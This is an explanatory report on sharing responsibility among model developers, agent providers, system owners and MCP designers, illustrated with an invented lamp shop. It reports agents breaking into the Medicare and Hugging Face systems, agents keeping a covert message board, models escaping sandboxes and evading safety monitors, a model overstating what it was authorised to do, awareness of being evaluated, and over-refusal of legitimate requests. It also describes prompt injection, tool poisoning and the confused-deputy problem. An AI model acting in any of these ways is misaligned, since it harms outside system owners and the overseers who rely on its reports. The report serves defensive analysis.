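# Who must prevent harm when many AI models connect to one business system

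## How AI models connect to a business system, and who controls each step

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out actions in other computer systems with little human involvement. Companies now let agents read and change the systems that run their business, such as customer databases and booking services. A single action usually involves several organisations. A model developer trains the model, and an agent provider, often a different company, builds it into a product. The system owner controls the business system and decides who may do what in it. A separate group of protocol designers maintains the common rules that models use to call outside systems. When an agent refunds the wrong customer or deletes the wrong records, more than one of these parties could have prevented it, and neither law nor industry practice has fully settled which of them should have done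 so.

The most widely used set of common rules is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted MCP in early 2025, and Anthropic gave it to the Linux Foundation that December, according to *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of a related protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits, a fourfold rise within the year.

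Agents also do more over these connections than they used to. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 public MCP tools, which are functions that an agent can call, and estimated their use from download counts. Tools that change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads are a rough measure because they do not show whether an agent ever called the tool. Software development accounts for 90% of downloads, and the count excludes companies' private connections.

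### One shop, three models

Larkfield Lamps, an invented firm, sells lighting online and keeps its orders in one database. Three AI models reach that database. Larkfield runs a support agent on its website, using a model it rents from a developer. Its bookkeeping supplier sells an agent that reads orders and corrects refunds using a second developer's model. Some shoppers use personal AI assistants to deal with the shop for them, and those assistants run on a third developer's model.

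Without a common protocol, developers have to write a connector for every pairing of a model with a system, so N models and K systems need N × K connectors. Krakauer and Schaad (2026), in *Where Does MCP Security End?*, describe these connectors as vendor-specific code, with its own login method and data format, which developers had to change whenever the model or the tool changed. With a common protocol, each model's application and each system needs only one connector, for a total of N + K. Three models and twenty systems then need 23 connectors instead of 60, and adding a fourth model takes one more connector instead of twenty.

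This is why models have become interchangeable. Larkfield can replace the model behind its support agent without changing the database connection, and a shopper's assistant that nobody at Larkfield has heard of can connect on the day it launches. For example, the payments company Stripe lists one server address in its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* documentation that Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor, VS Code or any other compatible application can use.

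A shared protocol reduces only the number of connectors. With three models and twenty systems, somebody would still have to test 60 combinations, because in any of them the model might misread a field or exceed its instructions.

### From a customer's words to a changed record

Ines, a customer, writes to Larkfield's support agent that her €60 lamp arrived broken and that she wants a refund on order 4417.

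Her message goes first to the **host**, the AI application that holds the conversation, which Larkfield runs. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation history, controls which outside services the agent may connect to, and enforces consent. The host combines Ines's message with Larkfield's instructions and a list of available tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. Whoever runs the host therefore sees why an action is about to happen, and can withhold a tool, cap an amount or hold a request until an employee approves it.

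The host sends this bundle to the **model**, which in Larkfield's case runs on the developer's machines. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request to use the refund tool on order 4417 for €60. Nothing in the database has changed yet. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) stresses that, however inappropriate the model's output, the agent software around it determines whether anything happens. The model developer can train the model to decline suspicious requests and can block traffic through its own service. But the developer cannot find out whether order 4417 belongs to Ines, or whether Larkfield has already refunded it, unless the host supplies those facts.

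At this point a person may step in. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. It can only recommend this because the protocol cannot enforce consent by itself. Which person can deny the call also matters, because a confirmation button on Ines's screen protects her from a refund she did not want but does little to protect Larkfield.

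The **client** is the connector inside the host, one for each outside service. It wraps the tool call in a standard message and sends it. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every message to carry the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The sender may also include the client application's name, but the name is unverified, and the *Overview* advises against relying on it for security decisions. No standard field identifies the model, so if the bookkeeping supplier changes its model, Larkfield cannot learn of it from these fields.

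The **server**, on the other side, is the service that exposes tools and data. Larkfield may write its own or use one from a software supplier, as Stripe's merchants do. By design, the server receives the tool's name and inputs but not the whole conversation. For example, it receives a request to refund €60 on order 4417, with no mention of the broken lamp. It can reject a refund of €600 on a €60 order, or the fiftieth refund in a minute, but it can't check whether Ines is telling the truth or whether a stranger's text prompted the request.

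The next step is the **authorisation check**, which determines whether this caller may do this action to this record. This is separate from checking who the caller is, because Ines can prove her identity and still have no right to a refund on her neighbour's order 4418. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) designers apply the same reasoning to the identifiers that servers issue for things like shopping baskets. They call such an identifier "a name, not a capability", meaning that it identifies the basket but doesn't give whoever holds it permission to use it. MCP's *security best practices* describe how an attacker who obtains or guesses another user's identifier can get a server that skips the check to work on that user's data. An order number carries the same risk. The system owner writes the authorisation rules or accepts its supplier's, and the check can stop any request that breaks them,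 whichever model produced it.

The owner can also reduce what it has to check by applying **least privilege** in advance, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. Larkfield's support agent needs to read orders and create refunds, but not to delete customers. Stripe tells its merchants to create agent keys with only the necessary permissions, and from December 2026 its MCP server no longer accepts full-access keys. Stripe's documentation also marks creating a refund as an action that needs human confirmation.

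The **database** then records the refund, and a payment service sends the money. Larkfield can set a final rule here, for example that refunds on an order may never exceed the amount paid. After this step, Larkfield can only try to reverse the payment.

The **log** comes too late to stop this refund, but it may help stop the next one. Larkfield's host can log the conversation, and its server can log the calls. The Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) standardises the labels that let one trace follow a call from the host, through the client and server, to the systems behind them. The parties have to pass those labels on and share their records, which is simple inside one company but harder across three. If a server mishandles credentials by simply forwarding the caller's access token, the systems behind it may also log the wrong source.

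The party that knows the reason for a request often doesn't know the state of the record. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) find the same split across AI supply chains generally. Developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use the models, while users know the use but may not know the limitations.

### Three arrangements

Ines's refund was the simple case because Larkfield ran nearly everything. The roles are divided differently when a vendor or a customer supplies the agent.

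| | Owner's own agent | Vendor's agent | Customer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the model | Larkfield | The bookkeeping vendor | The customer or the assistant's provider |
| Who runs the host and sees the conversation | Larkfield | The vendor | The assistant's provider |
| Whose access the agent uses | Larkfield's | Access that Larkfield grants the vendor | The customer's own account |
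| Who controls the server and the authorisation check | Larkfield | Larkfield | Larkfield |

With **the owner's own agent**, Larkfield is the agent provider, the system owner and the deployer (the organisation or professional that uses an AI system under its own authority). Only the model developer and the protocol designers are separate parties. This arrangement is convenient, but its weakness is that every shopper reaches the database through one agent with one powerful set of permissions. Larkfield must therefore make sure that each call stays within the rights of the shopper who prompted it.

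With **the vendor's agent**, the bookkeeping vendor writes the instructions and can swap the model. Larkfield deploys the product and decides how much access to grant, but it sees individual calls and seldom the reasoning or text that led to them. However, it can negotiate a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of a model swap.

Larkfield has no such control over **the customer's agent**. It didn't choose the assistant or the model, and it may have no contract with the company that supplies them. There may not even be a deployer, since a private shopper is neither an organisation nor a professional. But the assistant has only the shopper's own rights, so if Larkfield checks those properly, an assistant that goes wrong can affect only that customer's orders.

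Published threat models do not always distinguish these cases. *Owner-Harm* (2026) defines the owner as whoever deploys the agent, grants it access and answers for its actions. That definition fits Larkfield's support agent well but fits the shopper's assistant badly, because one party deploys the assistant and another owns the records it changes.

### Four ways harm arises

**The model errs or oversteps.** Without any attacker involved, a model may read order 4417 as 4471 or offer a refund that the shop's policy forbids. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) warns that agents optimised for helpfulness can unintentionally break security or compliance policies. Stein cites working agents whose mistakes deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. According to Stein, the model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, and the tools available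 determine whether harm follows. The model developer can work on reducing that tendency, while whoever grants access to the tools decides how much harm it can cause.

**Someone manipulates the model.** Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows them. For example, a fraudster might write in an order's delivery notes that the support desk must refund every recent order to a new card. When the agent opens that order, the model receives the note alongside Larkfield's real instructions. Krakauer and Schaad attribute this weakness to tool descriptions, retrieved data and commands all reaching the model as ordinary language in one channel, where it cannot reliably tell them apart.

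A fraudster who cannot issue refunds may mislead an agent that can. Security engineers call such an agent a **confused deputy**, meaning a trusted program misled into using its access for someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988. Krakauer and Schaad note that tighter permissions resolved his original case because conventional software behaves the same way each time. They see no equivalent cure for a model that can respond differently to identical input. Tighter permissions still limit what a misled agent can do, so the system owner has a useful defence even where the model developer has no certain one.

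**The connector is faulty or malicious.** A connector might pass an amount in cents to a database that expects euros, turning a €60 refund into €6,000. Or the bookkeeping vendor might install a third party's connector whose tool descriptions contain hidden instructions, an attack known as tool poisoning. Krakauer and Schaad point out that a poisoned description leaves no program file or build record for investigators to examine. Whoever wrote the connector or chose to install it is mainly responsible for preventing these harms.

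**The system permits what it should refuse.** The model and the connector may both work as intended. Ines asks for a refund on order 4418, the agent passes the request along, and the server pays because nobody wrote a rule to check that the order belongs to her account. The gap may have existed for years without causing harm if the old website never showed customers a refund button for other people's orders.

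Real incidents seldom fit one category. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case in which an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. The study raises the question of whether responsibility lies with the requester, the owner who had not configured access controls, or the model provider whose training left the agent susceptible. Any of them could probably have prevented the deletion, so looking for a single cause would not settle who had the duty to prevent it.

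### Preventing harm and paying for it

"Responsible" can mean that a party must take precautions, or that it must compensate the victim if precautions fail. The same party often has both duties, but they can fall to different parties. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, likewise separates liability from accountability, which it defines as an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it. It matches each party with the records it can use to do this: evaluation reports for the model provider, application logs for the firm that builds on the model, and audit trails for the organisation that deploys it.

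Burgess's rule for preventing harm is that whoever receives a request and is free to refuse it is responsible for accepting it. This gives the agent software a duty when it accepts the model's output, and the business system a duty when it grants access. The rule helps identify where someone could have stopped a refund. But it is one author's theory, and it gives little guidance on how much care each party owes or how to divide a loss among several parties that all accepted. Reed and colleagues would weigh each party's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. They also note that people's legal liability for their agents or machines has limits, and depends on whether they could foresee the risk and what precautions they took.

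Suppose a shopper's assistant asks for a refund on two lamps when only one was broken, and Larkfield's server pays without checking the claim. Larkfield was well placed to stop the payment, but it may still recover the money from the shopper, or from an insurer that could not have prevented the mistake.

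## What model developers can prevent, and what changes when the model is swapped

Only the developer can change how a model tends to behave. Larkfield can instruct its support agent to refuse refunds on other people's orders, but it can't retrain the model. An improvement by the developer also reaches every customer at once, including small firms that have built no protections of their own. But the developer does this work without seeing any particular customer's system.

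### Safeguards that only the developer can build

Training affects how readily a model refuses a harmful request, and whether it asks first when a request is unclear. Developers give the model practice tasks and reward the results they want, so a task that rewards cheating can teach the model to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 training environments with such flaws. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' simulated systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Neither the original model nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. In April 2026 the company froze its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. Customers could not have found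 those faults, because they see only the finished model.

Training cannot give a model the facts of a customer's business. A €600 refund may be routine for a furniture shop and absurd for Larkfield. If someone tells the support agent that she manages the shop and has approved the refund, the model has no staff list to check unless Larkfield supplies one. Anthropic's Claude models differ in how readily they accept such claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. Larkfield would therefore do better to write "never refund more than the order total" than to rely on the model to doubt such claims.

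Developers also train models to rank the text they receive. Instructions from the firm that runs the agent should outrank a user's requests, and a web page or delivery note should count only as information. The ranking works only if the host software labels each piece of text correctly, and the developer cannot know whether it does. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents. The agents could edit the files that held their operating instructions, and the host software sent those files to the model on every turn. An outsider who persuaded an agent to edit the files could therefore have given his words the same rank as the owner's instructions.

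Developers combine ranking with other defences against prompt injection, but how well these work depends heavily on where the agent operates. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to inject instructions into Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If each attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would have reached 86% after ten attempts. The lower figure after 200 suggests that repeated attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios but keep failing in others. A developer doesn't know which kind of scenario a customer's system resembles, who can write in the fields its agent reads, or how many attempts the system allows.

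A developer that runs the model on its own machines can also watch for misuse as it happens. Anthropic's generally available models come with classifiers, programs that scan inputs and outputs and block prohibited activity such as writing malware. The same model can therefore reach customers with different protections. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable so that anyone can use it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when those safeguards block a cybersecurity request, an older model answers instead. The model can thus change in the middle of a job without the customer swapping it.

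Classifiers of this kind screen for dangerous subjects. They would not flag a request to refund order 4418, which belongs to Ines's neighbour, because nothing in the request itself is suspicious. If the agent uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the model's developer may see none of the traffic.

Developers can also document failures that customers have not yet met. For example, while monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, which could still be almost 100 in a million. The finding gives Larkfield a reason to keep its own record of approvals instead of relying on the agent's account of them. But the rate comes from Anthropic's own work, and Anthropic has no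 way to know what it would be with Larkfield's refund tool.

### The same tests on different models

To measure how much the choice of model matters, testers keep the tasks the same and change the model. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI security, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, together tried prompt injections against models in 19 scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, gives the rates for three models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same website, covers destructive actions in coding tasks. Pogorelec covers the results of tests that Anthropic reported in November 2026, which used a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment that should keep an agent away from everything outside it).

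| What testers counted | Rate for each model |
|---|---|
| Prompt injections that succeeded on one attempt | Mythos Preview 0.1%, Sonnet 4.6 about 14%, Opus 4.6 about 18% |
| Destructive actions in coding tasks | Mythos Preview 18–25%, Opus 4.6 40–48% |
| Scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside its sandbox | Mythos 5.2 3.1%, Opus 5.5 3.3%, Mythos 5 39% |

The coding rates look high partly because testers wrote the beginning of the model's output and let it continue. The results therefore probably measure how readily a model continues a bad plan more than how often it would start one. The difference between the two models is more informative than either rate.

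In the sandbox test, Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files about twelve times as often as Mythos 5.2. A vendor that stayed on the older version to avoid retesting would have missed the chance to remove most of that risk without changing anything in its customers' systems.

A good result on one test may be a poor guide to results on another. Mythos 5's 39% came from a test of whether the model oversteps with no outsider involved. According to Anthropic, the model had earlier achieved the best score yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, which measures whether an outsider can mislead it. Larkfield needs both results because the tests cover different risks.

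All the models in the table come from Anthropic, so the figures don't show how Claude compares with other companies' models. *Agents of Chaos* used models from two developers, with four of its agents running on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. But the agents had different owners, tasks and conversations, and the study recorded individual failures instead of measuring rates. It provides good evidence that such failures happen in realistic conditions but little about which model is safer.

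### What a swap does to the odds

Suppose that Larkfield's three models turn 1%, 3% and 10% of improper requests into harmful tool calls. These rates are invented. The support agent's model, at 1%, carries 60% of the traffic. The bookkeeping supplier's model, at 3%, carries 30%, and the shoppers' assistants, at 10%, carry the remaining 10%. If improper requests arrive in the same proportions as ordinary ones, the average rate is:

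0.60 × 1% + 0.30 × 3% + 0.10 × 10% = 0.6% + 0.9% + 1.0% = 2.5%

The model with the least traffic accounts for 40% of the harm. If Larkfield swaps its support agent's model for a cheaper one with a 3% rate, the average rises to 3.7%, even though nobody has changed the database.

A fraudster who can choose will install the assistant that runs on the weakest model, where 10% of attempts succeed, four times the average. If attempts are independent, five of them give a 41% chance of at least one success, compared with 5% against the strongest model. If the developer of the strongest model cut its rate to zero, the average would fall only to 1.9%, and the fraudster's odds would not change.

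The relevant figure depends on who chooses the model. A fraudster who writes to the support desk has to deal with the model Larkfield picked. When customers bring their own agents, the fraudster chooses the model. Even 10% isn't an upper limit then, because the fraudster can use a model with its safeguards removed or write a simple program that sends the harmful request directly.

Swapping the model leaves the tools, permissions and server checks unchanged. It can change how often the agent refuses, how it ranks conflicting instructions, how well it resists injected text, and which company monitors it for misuse. A swap that improves one behavior can make another worse. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. A shop that made a similar swap for safety could find that its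 agent also refuses legitimate refund requests.

### When developers' own agents reached outside systems

In 2026 several developers disclosed that agents they ran themselves had acted on other organisations' systems. The best-documented case involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

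On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted anything. The main consequences for the Australian government were extra staff work, a rapid review and public embarrassment. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident might also have affected three other government systems.

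OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia another 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the message the next afternoon, but the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. The government was responsible for those nine days, and OpenAI for most of the overall delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

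Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning tools, was the first to detect an intrusion into its systems by an autonomous agent. OpenAI then announced that its own models, which had been taking part in an internal test of their capabilities, were responsible, according to SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had spent weeks exploiting its testing infrastructure before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*. The agents had left messages for later agents on an improvised message board. Researchers wiped the board without knowing it existed, and within two days the agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI had full control of the models, the agents and the test environment, but still did not notice in time to prevent the intrusion.

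OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access.

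Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it, and staff found it only in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. It said in September that it had notified everyone affected, by which time the January victim had waited at least six months to be told.

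AISI tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's cyber safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, describes milder cases. These included Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and it notified each agency and briefed the White House before publishing. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported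 that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

None of Larkfield's three arrangements fits these cases. The developer, or a tester working with its model, was also the deployer. The affected owner had not chosen the agent, granted it access or accepted its user as a customer. Such an owner cannot negotiate a contract or ask for notice of a model swap, and depends on the developer to prevent and report the intrusion. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told SBS News that the public was relying on OpenAI's goodwill to learn what had happened.

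The incidents don't show how often released products behave this way, because in the most serious ones the models ran without their normal safeguards, often on tests that reward persistence in getting past obstacles. But the problem also occurs outside security tests. The Medicare agent was doing ordinary research, and outside the laboratories, a customer's assistant removed a stranger from a gym waiting list.

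### How far an owner can rely on the model

The argument for putting safety in the model is strongest when a system's owner has no control over the agent. Services Australia could have fixed the flaw in its portal, but it could not have made OpenAI's agent less likely to look for one. Training can also be very effective, as the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test shows. Every business system that Mythos 5.2 connects to benefits from that improvement, whether or not its owner knows about the test.

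The objection is that an owner can't verify a model's behaviour or keep it fixed. Suppose Larkfield runs ten independent trials on a model before connecting it. If the model misbehaves in 39% of relevant scenarios, the trials will almost certainly reveal the problem. If it misbehaves in 3.1%, they have only about a 27% chance of doing so. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, Larkfield would need about 300 trials without a failure, and it would have to repeat them after every swap. Testing on this scale can rule out a terrible model but can't easily distinguish a good one from a fairly good one. It also covers only the situations Larkfield thought to include.

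Developers can run far more trials, but models increasingly recognise tests. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The 3.1% may therefore be too low as a guide to real use, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell by how much.

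Current tests also miss some attacks. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, such as a false entry in an agent's memory that takes effect weeks later. Chu also argues that a control in one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another. The argument assumes cleanly separate layers, which real products may not have. But it holds for Larkfield's check on who owns an order, because that check needs data the model may never receive.

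Keeping the model fixed is no easier. Anthropic published its documentation for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released Fable 5.2 ten weeks later, on 9 November. Pogorelec reports that the new version blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, although Anthropic says its safeguards are equally robust. Customers may welcome the change, but a firm that had tested its agent against the old version would have to test it again. Larkfield could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines and never updating it. But it would lose the developer's monitoring and later improvements, and would still not control the models that its bookkeeping supplier and shoppers use.

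Anthropic's response to its own incidents supports the objection. The company can retrain its models, inspect their internal workings and read every transcript, which no system owner can do. It is trying to correct their behaviour through training. But it also added a monitor that blocks suspicious actions before they run and alerts a person, moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation, and asked outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. Geoff Webb, an AI researcher at Monash University, made a similar point about the Hugging Face intrusion. In his view, the model had done what it was told, and the failure was that OpenAI "thought they'd put it inside a box it couldn't escape from".

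Larkfield can reasonably expect a good developer to reduce the number of harmful requests that reach its server. But that reduction isn't guaranteed, so a rule that must never fail, such as a ban on refunding more than the customer paid, needs enforcement that doesn't depend on which model sent the request.

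## What the connecting protocol can require, and what it leaves to others

Larkfield's support agent, its bookkeeping supplier's agent and every shopper's assistant reach its orders through MCP, so a rule in the protocol could cover them all, whichever models they run on. MCP's designers have written many such rules, but they publish them as a document. Other people turn that document into software and run the hosts and servers that ought to follow it.

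### Which rules fall on whom

The current version of MCP is dated 28 July 2026. Like many internet standards, it uses MUST for an absolute requirement and SHOULD for a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason. The main security rules are in the specification's pages on tools and authorisation, and in a companion guide to security best practices.

| Party | MUST | SHOULD |
|---|---|---|
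| Server | Check all tool inputs, control access, limit how often callers use tools, clean up outputs, and accept only access tokens issued for that server | State which permissions a request needs, and tie identifiers such as basket numbers to one user |
| Client and host | Distrust tool labels unless they come from a trusted server, name the intended server when asking for a token, and show the full command before a one-click set-up of a local server | Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the inputs before sending them, request only the permissions needed, and keep a log |
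| Authorisation server (the service that issues access tokens) | Follow OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving an application limited access to an account, with appropriate security | Identify itself in its replies |

The protocol's most demanding rules are for the server, so Larkfield or whoever supplies its server must meet them. The model developer has no duties under the protocol, because the rules cover the software that exchanges messages, not the model behind it.

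The Model Context Protocol recommends human approval for tool use but does not formally require it. The protocol's *Specification* (2025), the overview of the previous version, states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the document treats "must" as a formal requirement only when it is in capitals. The current page on tools makes human approval a SHOULD. A shopper's assistant that requests a refund without asking the shopper can therefore still conform to the standard.

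Some of the MUST requirements are vague. Servers MUST have "proper access controls", but the page on tools doesn't define "proper". The whole login procedure is optional. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), servers that clients reach over the web SHOULD follow the procedure if they support authorisation, and its detailed requirements apply only to those that do. Skipping logins may be reasonable for a public weather service, but a shop's order database needs them.

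The current version of MCP has dozens of normative security requirements, although one individual's draft submitted to the IETF, a body that sets internet standards, states that MCP has none. Software that ignores a MUST doesn't conform to the standard, but it can still connect unless the program at the other end detects the violation.

### What a message can't show

The security principles in the 2025 overview include user consent, privacy and caution with tools, but the overview states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

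Some other rules are easy to enforce because a breach is visible in the messages. A server can reject an expired token from a client, and a client can drop a malformed tool definition from a server. But no message shows whether an assistant asked Ines for her approval. Larkfield's server would receive the same request whether her assistant displayed a clear button or asked nobody.

The protocol also cannot detect the intent behind a request. An honest refund request and one prompted by a fraudster's hidden note can produce identical messages, so any rule based only on the message will either allow both refunds or block both.

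Adding information to the message is of limited help. If MCP had a field for the reason behind a request, a misled model would fill it with a misleading reason. A digital signature could prove who sent the request and that nobody had altered it, but not why the sender wanted it. Sending the whole conversation would let Larkfield look for signs of manipulation, but every shop would then receive its customers' private chats and need a reliable way to judge them.

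*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes the same gap, in which firewalls can't detect the intent behind an MCP message and a model's safety filters can't detect the later effects of a tool call.

The 2026 version gives servers a better way to ask for confirmation. Instead of completing a call, the server can return a question, such as whether to refund €60 to the original card, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. In the project's release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase welcomed this as a way to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. The change helps when a host is careless, because the question now comes from the server, whose operator knows what the action will do. A dishonest host can still send back "accept" without showing the question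 to anyone. For large refunds, Larkfield could get better evidence of consent by sending the customer to a confirmation page on its own website.

### How a remote server grants access

The protocol is most precise about logins. Suppose Ines's personal assistant connects to Larkfield for the first time, and Larkfield has adopted the authorisation rules.

1. The assistant's client sends a request without credentials. Larkfield's server refuses it with error 401 and points to a file that names its authorisation server. The refusal should also list the permissions, called scopes, that the request needs.
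2. The client reads the file, contacts the authorisation server and identifies itself. The preferred way is to give a web address where the application's maker publishes a description of it.
3. The client opens Ines's browser at the authorisation server. Its request names Larkfield's server as the target and lists the scopes it wants, such as reading orders and requesting refunds. Ines logs in and decides whether to approve.
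4. If she approves, the authorisation server sends a temporary code back through the browser. The client checks which authorisation server sent the code and exchanges it for an access token. It must also supply a secret that it created earlier, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.
5. The client attaches the token to every later request. Larkfield's server checks that the token is still valid and that the authorisation server issued it for Larkfield's server in particular.
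6. If the token lacks a scope that the request needs, the server should refuse with error 403 and name the missing scope. The client can go back to Ines for more permission, but it should give up after a few attempts.

Binding the token to one server limits the damage a bad server can do. If Ines also connects her assistant to a fraudulent shop, that shop receives a token, but Larkfield's server will reject it. The previous version of the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules already required this check.

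Scopes limit damage only if the server's owner defines them narrowly. If the server's first refusal lists no scopes, the client requests every scope the server advertises, so an owner that advertises broad permissions will tend to issue powerful tokens. The Model Context Protocol's security best practices recommend starting with low-risk read permissions and adding others when the user first needs them. They also warn against treating the scopes in a token as sufficient, so Larkfield must still check whose order it is refunding.

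The procedure also leaves some doubt about which program is asking for access. A published description shows that the application's maker controls a web domain. But if the assistant runs on Ines's own computer, a malicious program there can present a well-known assistant's address and collect the code, and Ines would see the familiar name on the consent screen. Larkfield can set its authorisation server to accept only assistants from domains it trusts, which gives it some choice over which agents customers use. However, Larkfield would still be approving the application rather than the model, which the provider can replace the next day.

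Consent may also come from someone who never sees the requests. Larkfield's support agent can log in as itself, with Larkfield's permissions, so no shopper has to approve the connection. In larger companies, an administrator can approve a connector once for the whole staff. Anthropic offers this for Claude, and employees get access through their existing groups. An administrator is probably a better judge of a connector than a hurried employee, but the administrator approves it before anyone knows what the agent will try to do.

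### What the 2026 revision tightened

The most substantial change to logins addresses attacks on a client that uses many authorisation servers, one of which an attacker controls. The attacker may trick the client into sending it a code that an honest server issued. Clients must now record which server they expect a reply from and compare it with the identity in the reply. This check gives no protection if the honest server omits its identity, which the protocol still allows because it only recommends including it (a SHOULD). The designers expect to make this a requirement (a MUST) in a later version.

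The revision's smaller changes include a ban on reusing a client's credentials with a different authorisation server (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*). The designers also began to retire an older system that lets clients register themselves automatically, though it still works for now. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* on the Agentic AI Foundation's blog, counts six refinements to authorisation and notes that none introduces a fundamentally new concept. They apply established login practice to agents, which makes access harder to steal or misdirect but does not stop an agent from using its legitimate access badly.

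Two features are more useful to an owner that wants to control actions. Requests sent over the web must now name the tool in a header, the outer part of the message. Larkfield could therefore use a gateway in front of its server to block the refund tool for certain callers without reading the rest of each request. A server may also show each caller only the tools that caller is permitted to use, so a bookkeeping agent with read-only access need not be shown the refund tool.

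The revision moved some work onto server developers. Earlier versions linked a series of requests in a session, which an attacker might take over by stealing its identifier. The new version has no sessions. Akamai, a network security company, says this removes that risk, but warns that applications now have to keep track of related requests themselves, using their own identifiers, such as basket numbers. The Agentic AI Foundation advises checking on every call that the identifier belongs to the caller. A developer who skips this check recreates the old weakness in the application, which the protocol doesn't control.

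### Why a "read-only" label proves little

In MCP, servers can label their tools with annotations. Four annotations describe risk: whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. A host can use them to decide when to interrupt the user. For example, it might run a read-only tool immediately but ask for confirmation before running a destructive one.

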